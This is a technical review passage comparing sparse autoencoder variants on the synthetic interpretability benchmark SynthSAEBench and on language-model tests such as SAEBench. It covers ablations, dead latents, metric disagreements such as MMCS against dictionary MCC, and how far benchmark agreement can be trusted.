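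JumpReLU and BatchTopK are nearly tied. JumpReLU explains slightly more variance, and BatchTopK has a slightly better dictionary. At high L0, JumpReLU does slightly worse on recovery, which surprised Chanin and Garriga-Alonso because the designs are so similar. In their earlier work, JumpReLU had the advantage at high L0. In planted data, that advantage came partly from JumpReLU settling near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties, which the benchmark's controller prevents by holding L0 to a target.

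L1 does worse here than the sweeps with independent features would suggest. At the same Zipf exponent of 0.5, Choi and colleagues found that L1 had a better dictionary than BatchTopK at all four sizes, but here it trails BatchTopK by 0.15 at an L0 of 25. No feature in this benchmark fires in more than about 40% of samples, so the gap can't be due to features that fire in every sample, which may have caused L1's failures at higher exponents. The trees and the narrow width are more likely causes, though the benchmark doesn't separate their effects.

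### Matching Pursuit fits superposition noise

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied superposition by changing the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping 16,384 features and an L0 of 25. With 256 dimensions, the data are nearly as demanding as Korznikov and colleagues' data, at 0.82 on the rough scale $K\ln(N/K)/d$ used earlier. This value falls to 0.14 with 1,536 dimensions.

As the dimension fell and overlap grew, four of the variants explained less variance. Matching Pursuit explained more, but its dictionary MCC and firing F1 got worse. Reconstruction and recovery diverged more sharply here than in any other ablation.

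The likely mechanism is chance alignment. After Matching Pursuit has subtracted the strongest features, the residual still contains rare features and errors from earlier choices. The algorithm then selects the latent that best fits this residual, whether or not the corresponding feature is present. In a low-dimensional space, some latent will fit fairly well by chance. For a random residual, the best of 4,096 random directions removes about 5% of the squared error in 256 dimensions, but less than 1% in 1,536. Matching Pursuit can make such a gain at every step because it computes a new residual each time, whereas a one-pass encoder selects all its latents without computing residuals.

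Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this overfitting, but the SAE can't be memorising a training set, as the term usually implies, because the generator supplies fresh samples throughout. The SAE really does lower the reconstruction error, in a way that doesn't require the planted features.

Two other results support this account. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made features fire more often and raised L0 in proportion, Matching Pursuit again explained more variance while the other variants did not, as expected if extra steps produce more chance matches. The same split between reconstruction and recovery also appeared in Choi and colleagues' largest setting with equal firing rates, where the data have no trees.

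Taking a fixed number of steps may also lower Matching Pursuit's F1. The version in *From Flat to Hierarchical* could stop early, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's version always selects the same number of latents, because they judged that early stopping complicated training without a demonstrated benefit. At an L0 of 25, a sample with only 15 active features must therefore have at least ten wrong latents. Per-sample TopK also selects a fixed number of latents but uses an ordinary encoder, so it would be a useful control. The comparison doesn't include it, though Korznikov and colleagues later trained one on the benchmark. The fixed number of steps can't explain the trend with dimension, because the number of active features was the same at every dimension.

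Matching Pursuit's dictionary is also better than you would expect from its F1. Its MCC is 0.69, well above L1's 0.60, even though its latents fire less accurately than L1's. Much of its problem is in choosing which latents to activate.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest more generally that expressive encoders can easily exploit superposition noise, which might explain why simple linear encoders are hard to beat. The follow-up post shows that this depends on how the encoder uses its added expressiveness. Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, ran most of the post's experiments and combined several changes to Matryoshka. One was an encoder based on LISTA, a 2010 method that learns to approximate iterative sparse coding. After the usual encoding step, this encoder encodes the residual with the same weights and adds 0.3 times the result to its first estimate. Together, the changes raised F1 from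 0.88 to 0.97 and dictionary MCC from 0.78 to 0.84.

A single small correction worked best. With more than three corrections, or with a learned step size, the SAE explained more variance but no longer tracked the planted features well, much like Matching Pursuit.

A reader of the post reached an F1 of 0.989 with a different correction, applied only after training. It measures how much worse the reconstruction would be without each active latent and turns off those that contribute too little. This uses the residual to remove latents, while Matching Pursuit uses it to add them. Because the correction isn't used during training, it can't shift the dictionary towards directions that merely reduce error.

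These scores show that encoders can still improve on the benchmark, but they don't yet show a general improvement. Claude ran many experiments against one fixed synthetic model, and the post's author suspects that much of the gain comes from over-optimising for that model. The author planned to test the changes on generators with different properties.

### Correlation, firing rates, magnitudes and depth

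The remaining ablations change the ranking less. One varied the scale of the random correlations from 0 to 0.25 (the default is 0.1). Stronger correlation increased the explained variance of every variant except Matryoshka, slightly lowered F1 and had mixed effects on dictionary MCC. Better reconstruction with lower F1 is consistent with hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think superposition and hierarchy probably mask most of the effect of correlation. The correlations in this generator may also be too weak to have a large effect, so the result doesn't contradict the two-feature and five-feature experiments, where much stronger correlations did serious damage.

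The ablation on firing rates multiplied all the firing probabilities by a common factor and changed L0 to match, from 25 to 12.5 when the probabilities were halved. Matryoshka still had the best recovery and Matching Pursuit the best reconstruction, which is evidence that the ranking doesn't depend on one level of true sparsity. The ablation provides little evidence about unequal firing rates, which caused the clearest reversals in Choi and colleagues' sweep, because a common factor leaves the ratio between common and rare features roughly unchanged.

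A wider spread of firing magnitudes raised dictionary MCC and lowered F1 for all five variants. Strong firings make a direction easier to learn because they dominate the squared error. But a wider spread also produces more weak firings, which are hard to distinguish from interference. With 34 active features of magnitude near 5 in 768 dimensions, interference typically has a size of about 1, so a latent can easily miss a feature that fires with magnitude 0.5, which F1 counts as a false negative.

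The order stayed broadly the same, with Matryoshka best on recovery and Matching Pursuit best on reconstruction. Matching Pursuit's F1 fell along with the others', although recovery theory suggests that a wider spread of magnitudes should help it by making its first choices clearer. Either the magnitudes still weren't spread widely enough to help, or the harm from fitting the residual outweighs the benefit of clearer first choices.

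In the last ablation, each node has two children instead of four, and the trees are six levels deep instead of three. The order again stayed broadly the same at an L0 of 25. Matryoshka's prefixes still closely match the levels of the tree, so this result doesn't show whether its success depends on that match. The first five levels now end at 128, 384, 896, 1,920 and 3,968 features, and all four of Matryoshka's usual prefixes lie within 128 latents of one of these boundaries. The ablation also changes more than depth, because trees of this shape would contain 16,256 features, or 99% of the total, compared with 66% by default.

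All these ablations use an L0 of 25, or its equivalent when firing rates change. That is close to the best setting for Matryoshka but above the best for BatchTopK and JumpReLU. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka already scores below BatchTopK on dictionary MCC, so repeating the ablations there could show more reversals.

### Dead latents and a new loss for Matryoshka

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that Matryoshka does worse at low L0 because of dead latents rather than a fundamental weakness in its design. At an L0 of 15, BatchTopK has some dead latents and Matryoshka has more. Most of these dead latents do fire, but so rarely that the training procedure counts them as dead.

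The standard remedy is the auxiliary loss from TopK. It asks dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active latents have missed, which gives them a gradient. In a Matryoshka SAE, this sends the wrong signal to latents near the start of the list. A latent among the first 128 should help the shortest prefix, which leaves a large error, but the standard loss trains it on the much smaller error of the whole SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore compute a separate loss for each prefix $m$:

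$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux},m} = s_m\,\big\|\hat{e}_m - (x - \hat{x}_m)\big\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $\hat{e}_m$ approximates its error using only dead latents outside the previous prefix. The factor $s_m$ shrinks the loss when few latents are dead. The auxiliary loss treats the error $x - \hat{x}_m$ as a fixed target, so it can't change the main reconstruction.

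At the lowest L0, the new loss cut the number of dead latents from roughly 500 to about 100. It also improved recovery, most clearly at low L0, so Matryoshka could rank lower on the same data if trained with the standard loss.

Dead latents probably don't explain the whole drop. Matryoshka's dictionary MCC falls by 0.047 as L0 goes from 25 to 20. Even if 100 latents had no similarity to any feature, they would lower the average over 4,096 latents by only about 0.02, so the surviving latents must have got worse too. One possible cause is hedging, since an L0 of 20 is below the number of features the SAE is meant to track, and the short prefixes have even fewer active latents. Starting a Matryoshka SAE from the planted directions at an L0 of 20 would show whether its latents can stay there during training.

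JumpReLU had about 200 dead latents with settings that Anthropic recommends for language models, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso raised its initial threshold from 0.1 to 0.5, changed the initial size of its decoder directions and replaced its auxiliary loss with TopK's. L1 avoided dead latents as long as its penalty increased gradually at the start of training, and Matching Pursuit never had any. The changes to Matryoshka and JumpReLU mean that the benchmark compares training recipes as well as designs, but they don't look like favouritism, because they fixed problems that the other variants mostly didn't have.

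### What the benchmark holds fixed

The SAE always has 4,096 latents, so the comparison can't show which advantages depend on having fewer latents than features. Width is worth varying because, in the two-feature experiments, correlation damaged the L1 SAE's directions at half width but not at full width. Testing a width of 16,384 would show how much of Matryoshka's lead remains when every feature can have its own latent.

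The number of planted features also stays at 16,384 whenever an SAE is trained. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied it from 128 to about a million only to measure how fast the generator runs. They also measured the overlap between random directions and found that going from 16,000 features to a million adds surprisingly little. They infer that 16,000 is a reasonable stand-in for the much larger number in a language model. That argument addresses interference between features, but not whether SAEs can still learn the features when there are more of them. In Choi and colleagues' sweep, most variants stopped identifying the features reliably as the number of features quadrupled, although the recovery ratio barely changed.

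The most important gap is that no ablation removes the trees. Matryoshka's dictionary MCC never exceeded BatchTopK's in the sweep with independent features, but it does in the benchmark at an L0 of 25. Hierarchy is the obvious explanation and fits both the absorption calculation and the purpose of the nested loss, but differences between the two studies in SAE width relative to the number of features, training length, magnitudes and auxiliary loss could also contribute.

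Each ablation also changes only one property of the same default, so the benchmark can't detect interactions between properties. For instance, stronger correlation might matter more without trees, or Matryoshka might lose its lead under greater superposition when L0 is too low. Every feature is still a single direction with a positive magnitude, and no ablation makes related features point in similar directions.

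Testing the role of hierarchy would take about three hours on one H100, a high-end graphics processor. The test would train Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with five seeds each on a version of the benchmark without trees, with everything else unchanged. The generator's code accepts a custom configuration, and each SAE takes 15 to 20 minutes to train.

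## Whether the benchmark's order holds in re-runs and in language models

Korznikov and colleagues also trained four variants on SynthSAEBench, and their ranking seems to contradict the one its designers found. Matryoshka came last, although it had led on recovery in the designers' tests, and TopK, which the designers had left out, came first by a wide margin.

| Variant | MMCS, k = 20 | MMCS, k = 100 | Explained variance, k = 20 | Explained variance, k = 100 |
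|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.644 | 0.825 | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| JumpReLU | 0.441 | 0.499 | 0.844 | 0.889 |
| BatchTopK | 0.322 | 0.489 | 0.799 | 0.891 |
| Matryoshka | 0.309 | 0.375 | 0.773 | 0.840 |

They read this as confirming their 100-dimensional experiment, in which only TopK recovered the planted features when all fired equally often.

Among the three variants that both teams trained, Matryoshka drops from first to last, but the size of the drop depends on L0 and the metric. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka's dictionary MCC was already 0.007 below BatchTopK's in the benchmark designers' results, and it is 0.013 below in Korznikov and colleagues' results. The designers found a clear Matryoshka lead at that L0 on firing F1, which Korznikov and colleagues did not report. TopK's lead, JumpReLU's lead over BatchTopK, and how low most recovery scores are surprise more than Matryoshka's drop.

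### What differed between the two runs

| | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|
| SAE width | Same settings as the 100-dimensional experiment, which used 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Active latents | 20 and 100 | 15 to 45 |
| Training samples | Not stated | 200 million |
| Learning rate and batch size | Not stated | 0.0003 and 1,024 |
| Auxiliary loss | Not stated | TopK's for BatchTopK, a separate loss per prefix for Matryoshka |
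| Spread across seeds | Not given | Five seeds |
| Recovery metric | MMCS | Dictionary MCC and firing F1 |

The differences in metric and L0 range are documented. The difference in width is inferred from one sentence, in which Korznikov and colleagues say they reused their earlier hyperparameters. They trained their language-model SAEs with a learning rate of 0.0002 and a public training library, but they don't say whether the benchmark run used the same setup.

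The auxiliary loss could explain a small part of Matryoshka's fall. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that their per-prefix loss helped Matryoshka most at low L0, so Matryoshka should do worse at $k=20$ with the standard loss. The auxiliary loss can't explain why TopK is so far ahead of BatchTopK. BatchTopK's limit allows every pattern of activity that TopK's does, so the limit alone shouldn't lower explained variance by ten percentage points. A difference in training or implementation seems more likely, but that is a guess.

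JumpReLU's L0 depends on how its penalty was tuned. An L0 above 20 would explain why JumpReLU reconstructs better here than in the designers' run (0.844 against 0.791), but this explanation is also a guess.

### How a metric can reverse an order

MMCS and dictionary MCC can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. For example, with four perpendicular features and two latents, one dictionary could contain $f_1$ and $f_2$ exactly, while the other contains two equal mixtures, $(f_1+f_3)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_2+f_4)/\sqrt{2}$.

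| Dictionary | Dictionary MCC | MMCS |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | $(1+1)/2 = 1$ | $(1+1+0+0)/4 = 0.5$ |
| Two mixtures | $(0.707+0.707)/2 = 0.707$ | $4 \times 0.707/4 = 0.707$ |

Dictionary MCC averages over the matched pairs, so the two features without a latent don't affect it. MMCS averages over all four features, so each missing feature counts as a zero and each mixture counts twice. Most users would prefer the first dictionary, because each of its latents indicates one particular feature when it fires.

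The same happens at the benchmark's scale. With $N$ perpendicular features and $M$ latents, a dictionary of exact features has an MMCS of $M/N$, while a dictionary of equal mixtures of features reaches $\sqrt{M/N}$, the highest possible value. For 4,096 latents and 16,384 features, these scores are 0.25 and 0.5. In 768 dimensions, a feature without a latent has a similarity of about 0.13 to its closest latent by chance, which raises the exact dictionary's score to about 0.35. A perfect SAE of the recommended width would therefore score below the 0.441 that JumpReLU got in this run.

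This calculation removes part of the apparent conflict. If the designers' BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 20 had only chance similarity with the features they don't track, their MMCS would be just under 0.3, close to the 0.322 and 0.309 that Korznikov and colleagues report. Explained variance, which both teams define the same way, is also close, at 0.799 against 0.789 for BatchTopK and 0.773 against 0.770 for Matryoshka. For these two variants, the teams may have trained SAEs of similar quality and scored them differently.

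TopK's scores don't fit this explanation. The benchmark's features overlap a little, which raises the maximum score. If the features sharing a latent all overlapped by 0.15, the average overlap between a feature and its nearest neighbour, the maximum would be about 0.56 for 3,200 latents and 0.60 for 4,096. TopK scored 0.644 at $k=20$ and 0.825 at $k=100$. Either the SAEs were wider than the paper implies, or the score was not averaged over all 16,384 features. A wider SAE would also help account for TopK explaining 90% of the variance with 20 latents, when Matching Pursuit at a width of 4,096 explained 83%.

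Korznikov and colleagues matched the SAE's width to the number of planted features in their 100-dimensional data. If they did the same here, using 16,384 latents, then BatchTopK and Matryoshka scored low because they failed to recover features. Matryoshka's lead in the designers' run might then depend on the SAE being narrow. If the width was 3,200, either the TopK figures or the description of the metric is wrong.

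The higher MMCS at $k=100$ isn't clear evidence of better recovery either. About 34 features are active in a typical sample, so at least 66 of the 100 latents can't each match a separate active feature. In a narrow SAE, latents that blend several features would raise MMCS.

A direct check would be to train TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs with the designers' recipe, using five seeds each, and score every SAE with both metrics. This would take about six hours on one H100.

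### A constant offset in the data

The two teams trained on the same generator, so the data can't explain their disagreement. But a generator setting that neither team varied can decide how many latents an SAE has to work with. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, study activations in which a few dimensions have a large, nearly constant value on every input. They measure the size of this offset as

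$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension.

The offset can kill latents before training begins. With biases at zero, the pre-activation of a latent with encoder direction $w$ splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If one dimension is always near 1,000 and a latent's weight on it is −0.01, that dimension adds about −10 to the latent's total for every input. When the other dimensions vary by about 1, no input can lift the total above zero, so the latent never fires and gets no gradient. With a weight of +0.01, the latent fires on every input.

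For random initial weights, Simon and colleagues derive the expected share of dead latents as

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $C$ is about 4.26 for 100,000 test samples, and $t_k$ is the level that only a share $k/n$ of $n$ latents exceeds. The second formula is larger because a TopK latent must also beat its competitors. With $k=64$ and 8,192 latents, the formulas give:

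| $\gamma$ | Dead with ReLU alone | Dead with TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |

In synthetic data where $\gamma$ was set directly, the number of dead latents rose with each increase in $\gamma$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, from language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first kind of death and 0.89 with the second.

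Training revives some latents, but slowly if the offset is large. A latent that is dead only because other latents outrank it can recover when their activations shrink, and TopK's auxiliary loss speeds this up. A latent whose pre-activation is always negative cannot recover until the SAE's bias has learned the mean, and the auxiliary loss doesn't help with that. At high $\gamma$, 75–90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Subtracting the mean from the data before training cut initial deaths from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, a protein-structure model.

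An offset could change a ranking because, at the start of training, it disables at most about half of an L1 SAE's latents but nearly all of a TopK SAE's. Simon and colleagues did not compare how well the variants recover features, so nobody has shown that this happens. An offset is unlikely to matter for SynthSAEBench, where the planted bias has a norm of 0.5 and a typical activation has a norm of 28. Its $\gamma$ is roughly 0.2 once the features' average contribution is included. GPT-2's $\gamma$ is below 1, and every language model in the study had at least one SAE configuration with no dead latents. The risk is greater for anyone who applies the benchmark's order to protein or vision models.

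### Matryoshka on language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that results on their benchmark transfer to language models, because the same patterns appear in both. For Matryoshka, they cite results from *SAEBench*, in which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M.

On Gemma, Matryoshka scored best on five of eight metrics at an L0 between 40 and 200:

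- *absorption*, tested on features for a word's first letter;
- *sparse probing*, which predicts a known concept from one or a few latents;
- *RAVEL*, which edits one fact about an entity, such as a city's country, and checks that others don't change;
- *spurious correlation removal* (SCR), which deletes latents to remove an unwanted cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions;
- *targeted probe perturbation* (TPP), which deletes the latents for one class and checks that classifiers for other classes still work.

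The language models' reconstruction results also resemble the benchmark's. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK was best on Gemma, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated (another variant), Matryoshka, a variant with a gradually changing penalty, and L1. On the planted data, L1 also scored below Matryoshka and Matryoshka below BatchTopK, with BatchTopK and JumpReLU nearly tied. Korznikov and colleagues found TopK far ahead of BatchTopK on reconstruction, so on this point the language-model results look more like the designers' run.

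On Gemma, however, Matryoshka was often no longer the best above an L0 of 200. L1, the weakest design overall, was best at predicting concepts from a single latent when it had 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's SCR advantage disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues reasonably suggest that the smaller model represents the tested concepts less well, but SynthSAEBench copies the activation norms of this same model.

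Matryoshka often does well both in the planted data and on Gemma-2-2B, but L0 may affect its lead in opposite directions. In the planted data, it lost its lead on dictionary MCC when L0 fell from 25, about the number of active features the SAE can track, to 20. *Sparse but Wrong* estimated that a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B needs an L0 of about 200 to 250. If that rough estimate is right, Matryoshka leads on Gemma mostly where L0 is too low and loses its lead near the L0 the layer needs. The planted data suggest the opposite pattern, with a strong lead near the right L0 and a weak lead or none below it.

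Absorption got worse with more latents in every design, but only slightly in Matryoshka, so Matryoshka's advantage grew with width. The synthetic comparison uses a single width and can't show whether the advantage also grows on synthetic data.

### Matching Pursuit on language models

In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (2025), Chanin compared Matching Pursuit with BatchTopK and Matryoshka on Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens, with an L0 of about 85 or 265. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best at both L0 values, and Matryoshka did worst. On more than a hundred concept-prediction tasks, Matching Pursuit scored clearly below the other two, whether the classifier used one latent or 16.

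SynthSAEBench later showed the same combination of best reconstruction and worst firing F1. The combination appears at two values of L0 and on many tasks, so it is probably not an accident of one metric. But Chanin trained only a few SAEs and calls the work "not a rigorous analysis".

The absorption result is harder to reconcile with the small experiments, where Matching Pursuit exactly recovered planted trees if sibling features overlapped little. On Gemma, it had much more absorption than the other two variants, and Matryoshka had the least. This is possibly because a latent pointing along the sum of a parent and child removes both in one step, which helps when the number of steps is limited. In the tree experiment, Matching Pursuit could keep adding latents until the residual was small. But one of the Matching Pursuit SAEs on Gemma took a fixed 85 steps per sample and the others could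 stop early, and all of them did badly. Chanin also considers it possible that the absorption metric doesn't work properly for Matching Pursuit, though he knows of no specific fault.

These SAEs also had no dead latents, as on the benchmark. Their main practical drawback was training time. The versions that could stop early took about 24 hours, compared with about two for an ordinary SAE.

### What the language-model scores can distinguish

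The order of SAEs in language models can support the synthetic order only if the language-model scores separate good dictionaries from bad ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with three handicapped SAEs. The first kept its decoder directions near their random starting values, the second froze them there, and the third had a frozen random encoder.

The table compares a fully trained BatchTopK SAE with all three on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 160. For each version, it shows results from the better of two random initialisations, which is the one Korznikov and colleagues used in their main comparison.

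| Version | Explained variance | Concept prediction, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

No handicapped version does well on every measure, but on each of the last two, one comes close to the trained SAE or beats it. In a later layer of Gemma, nearly every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on RAVEL, so the scores there hardly help to tell the versions apart.

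The version that stays near its starting point is only mildly handicapped, because a latent that starts perpendicular to a feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, about the same as L1's dictionary MCC on SynthSAEBench. With only three seeds each, the fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the handicapped ones in 21 of 30 comparisons on concept prediction and 20 of 30 on RAVEL, so the scores contain some information about training.

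On one-latent concept prediction, BatchTopK led JumpReLU by 0.017 in the middle layer of Gemma but trailed it by 0.007 in the later layer and by 0.032 in Llama-3-8B. The standard deviations across seeds were about 0.03 to 0.04, so these differences are weak evidence about which variant is better.

This also weakens Korznikov and colleagues' argument that TopK's advantage on planted data is an artifact. Handicapped TopK SAEs scored about as well as trained ones on Gemma, but that doesn't show that TopK lacks a good dictionary if these metrics can't reliably detect one.

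Chanin's audit of SAEBench uses planted features to measure the problem. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench (five variants at seven values of L0) and evaluated them on synthetic versions of three SAEBench tests. The table shows the rank correlation between each test and two measures of true quality. A correlation of 1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as the quality measure, and 0 means its ranking is unrelated to quality.

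| Test | Latents used or deleted | With dictionary MCC | With firing F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, features within the SAE's range | 1 | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| | 16 | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| | 500 | +0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing tracks dictionary quality fairly well, even though it never uses the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, its sparse probing score only changed from 0.858 to 0.857. The two probably correlate because SAEs that learn good directions also tend to learn good encoders. Sparse probing also saturates. Probes using 16 latents were over 99% accurate on nearly every SAE trained on synthetic data, although the SAEs' dictionary MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

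SCR is useful only when it deletes few latents. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise results with 20 deleted latents, where SCR still correlates positively with dictionary quality, so the audit doesn't invalidate Matryoshka's SCR advantage. TPP is much worse. With ten deleted latents, it is unrelated to dictionary quality, and SAEs that detect features more accurately tend to score lower. With 500 deleted latents, both SCR and TPP fell during the training of real SAEs on Gemma.

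In the audit, Chanin also tested whether these correlations hold when the generator changes. He halved the firing rates, raised them by half, or widened the spread of magnitudes, and trained five new SAEs on each version. SCR's correlation with dictionary MCC ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, which he takes as evidence that SCR is fragile. But the correlation for sparse probing, which he recommends, ranged from 0.00 to +1.00 on the same SAEs. He attributes the 0.00 correlation to the way dictionary MCC changes with L0 in that version. With only five SAEs per generator, both ranges are weak evidence.

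Measurement noise also makes small score differences unreliable. Chanin scored one fixed Gemma SAE five times and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to indicate a real difference. The threshold for one-latent prediction was 0.035 on SAEBench's original five datasets and 0.004 on a newer set of 113. The threshold for TPP with 50 deleted latents was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094. These thresholds cover only variation from repeated scoring, and retraining the SAE adds more.

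Matryoshka's five wins on SAEBench therefore deserve different weight. The TPP win should count for very little. The sparse probing and SCR wins are moderate evidence of a better dictionary. RAVEL gives consistent scores when repeated, but an SAE with nearly random directions can match a trained one on it. The audit did not test the absorption metric, but that metric diagnoses the specific failure that Matryoshka's loss targets, and Matryoshka wins on it by a large margin, so less absorption is the best-supported of its advantages on language models.

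### How much agreement between two uncertain orders proves

Suppose the synthetic benchmark has a probability $p$ of correctly predicting which of two variants is better on language models, and the language-model tests have a probability $q$ of getting the same comparison right. If their errors are independent and neither variant is favoured in advance, then when they agree, they are right with probability

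$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)}.$$

If the two make mistakes independently, agreement raises the probability that they are right from 0.7 to 0.84, or from 0.6 to only 0.69. If they always make the same mistakes, agreement doesn't change the probability.

Chanin worked on SAEBench, SynthSAEBench, the Matching Pursuit comparison and the audit, so their errors probably aren't independent. All four may share similar training recipes and ideas about what makes a good latent. The language-model results for Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit also came before SynthSAEBench, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso knew which patterns a realistic generator should reproduce when they chose theirs. That is a sensible way to design a benchmark, but reproducing known results is weaker evidence than predicting new ones.

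The agreement also doesn't extend to a complete ranking. When Chanin compared two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma, the rankings from different SAEBench metrics had an average correlation of 0.44. For four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, the average was 0.08. Language-model tests can therefore support large contrasts, such as Matching Pursuit's good reconstruction and poor concept prediction, but not small ones, such as the order of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. They also can't settle the disagreement over MMCS, because we don't have a list of any language model's features.

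A stronger test would start from a synthetic result that nobody has yet checked on a language model, such as the one in *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs*. Its changes to Matryoshka improved recovery on the benchmark, but when the post appeared, its author had not yet verified that they help on language models. The 113-dataset version of sparse probing is sensitive enough to detect a moderate gain. If the changes also improve concept prediction on Gemma across several training seeds, the benchmark will have predicted a result that was unknown when it was built.
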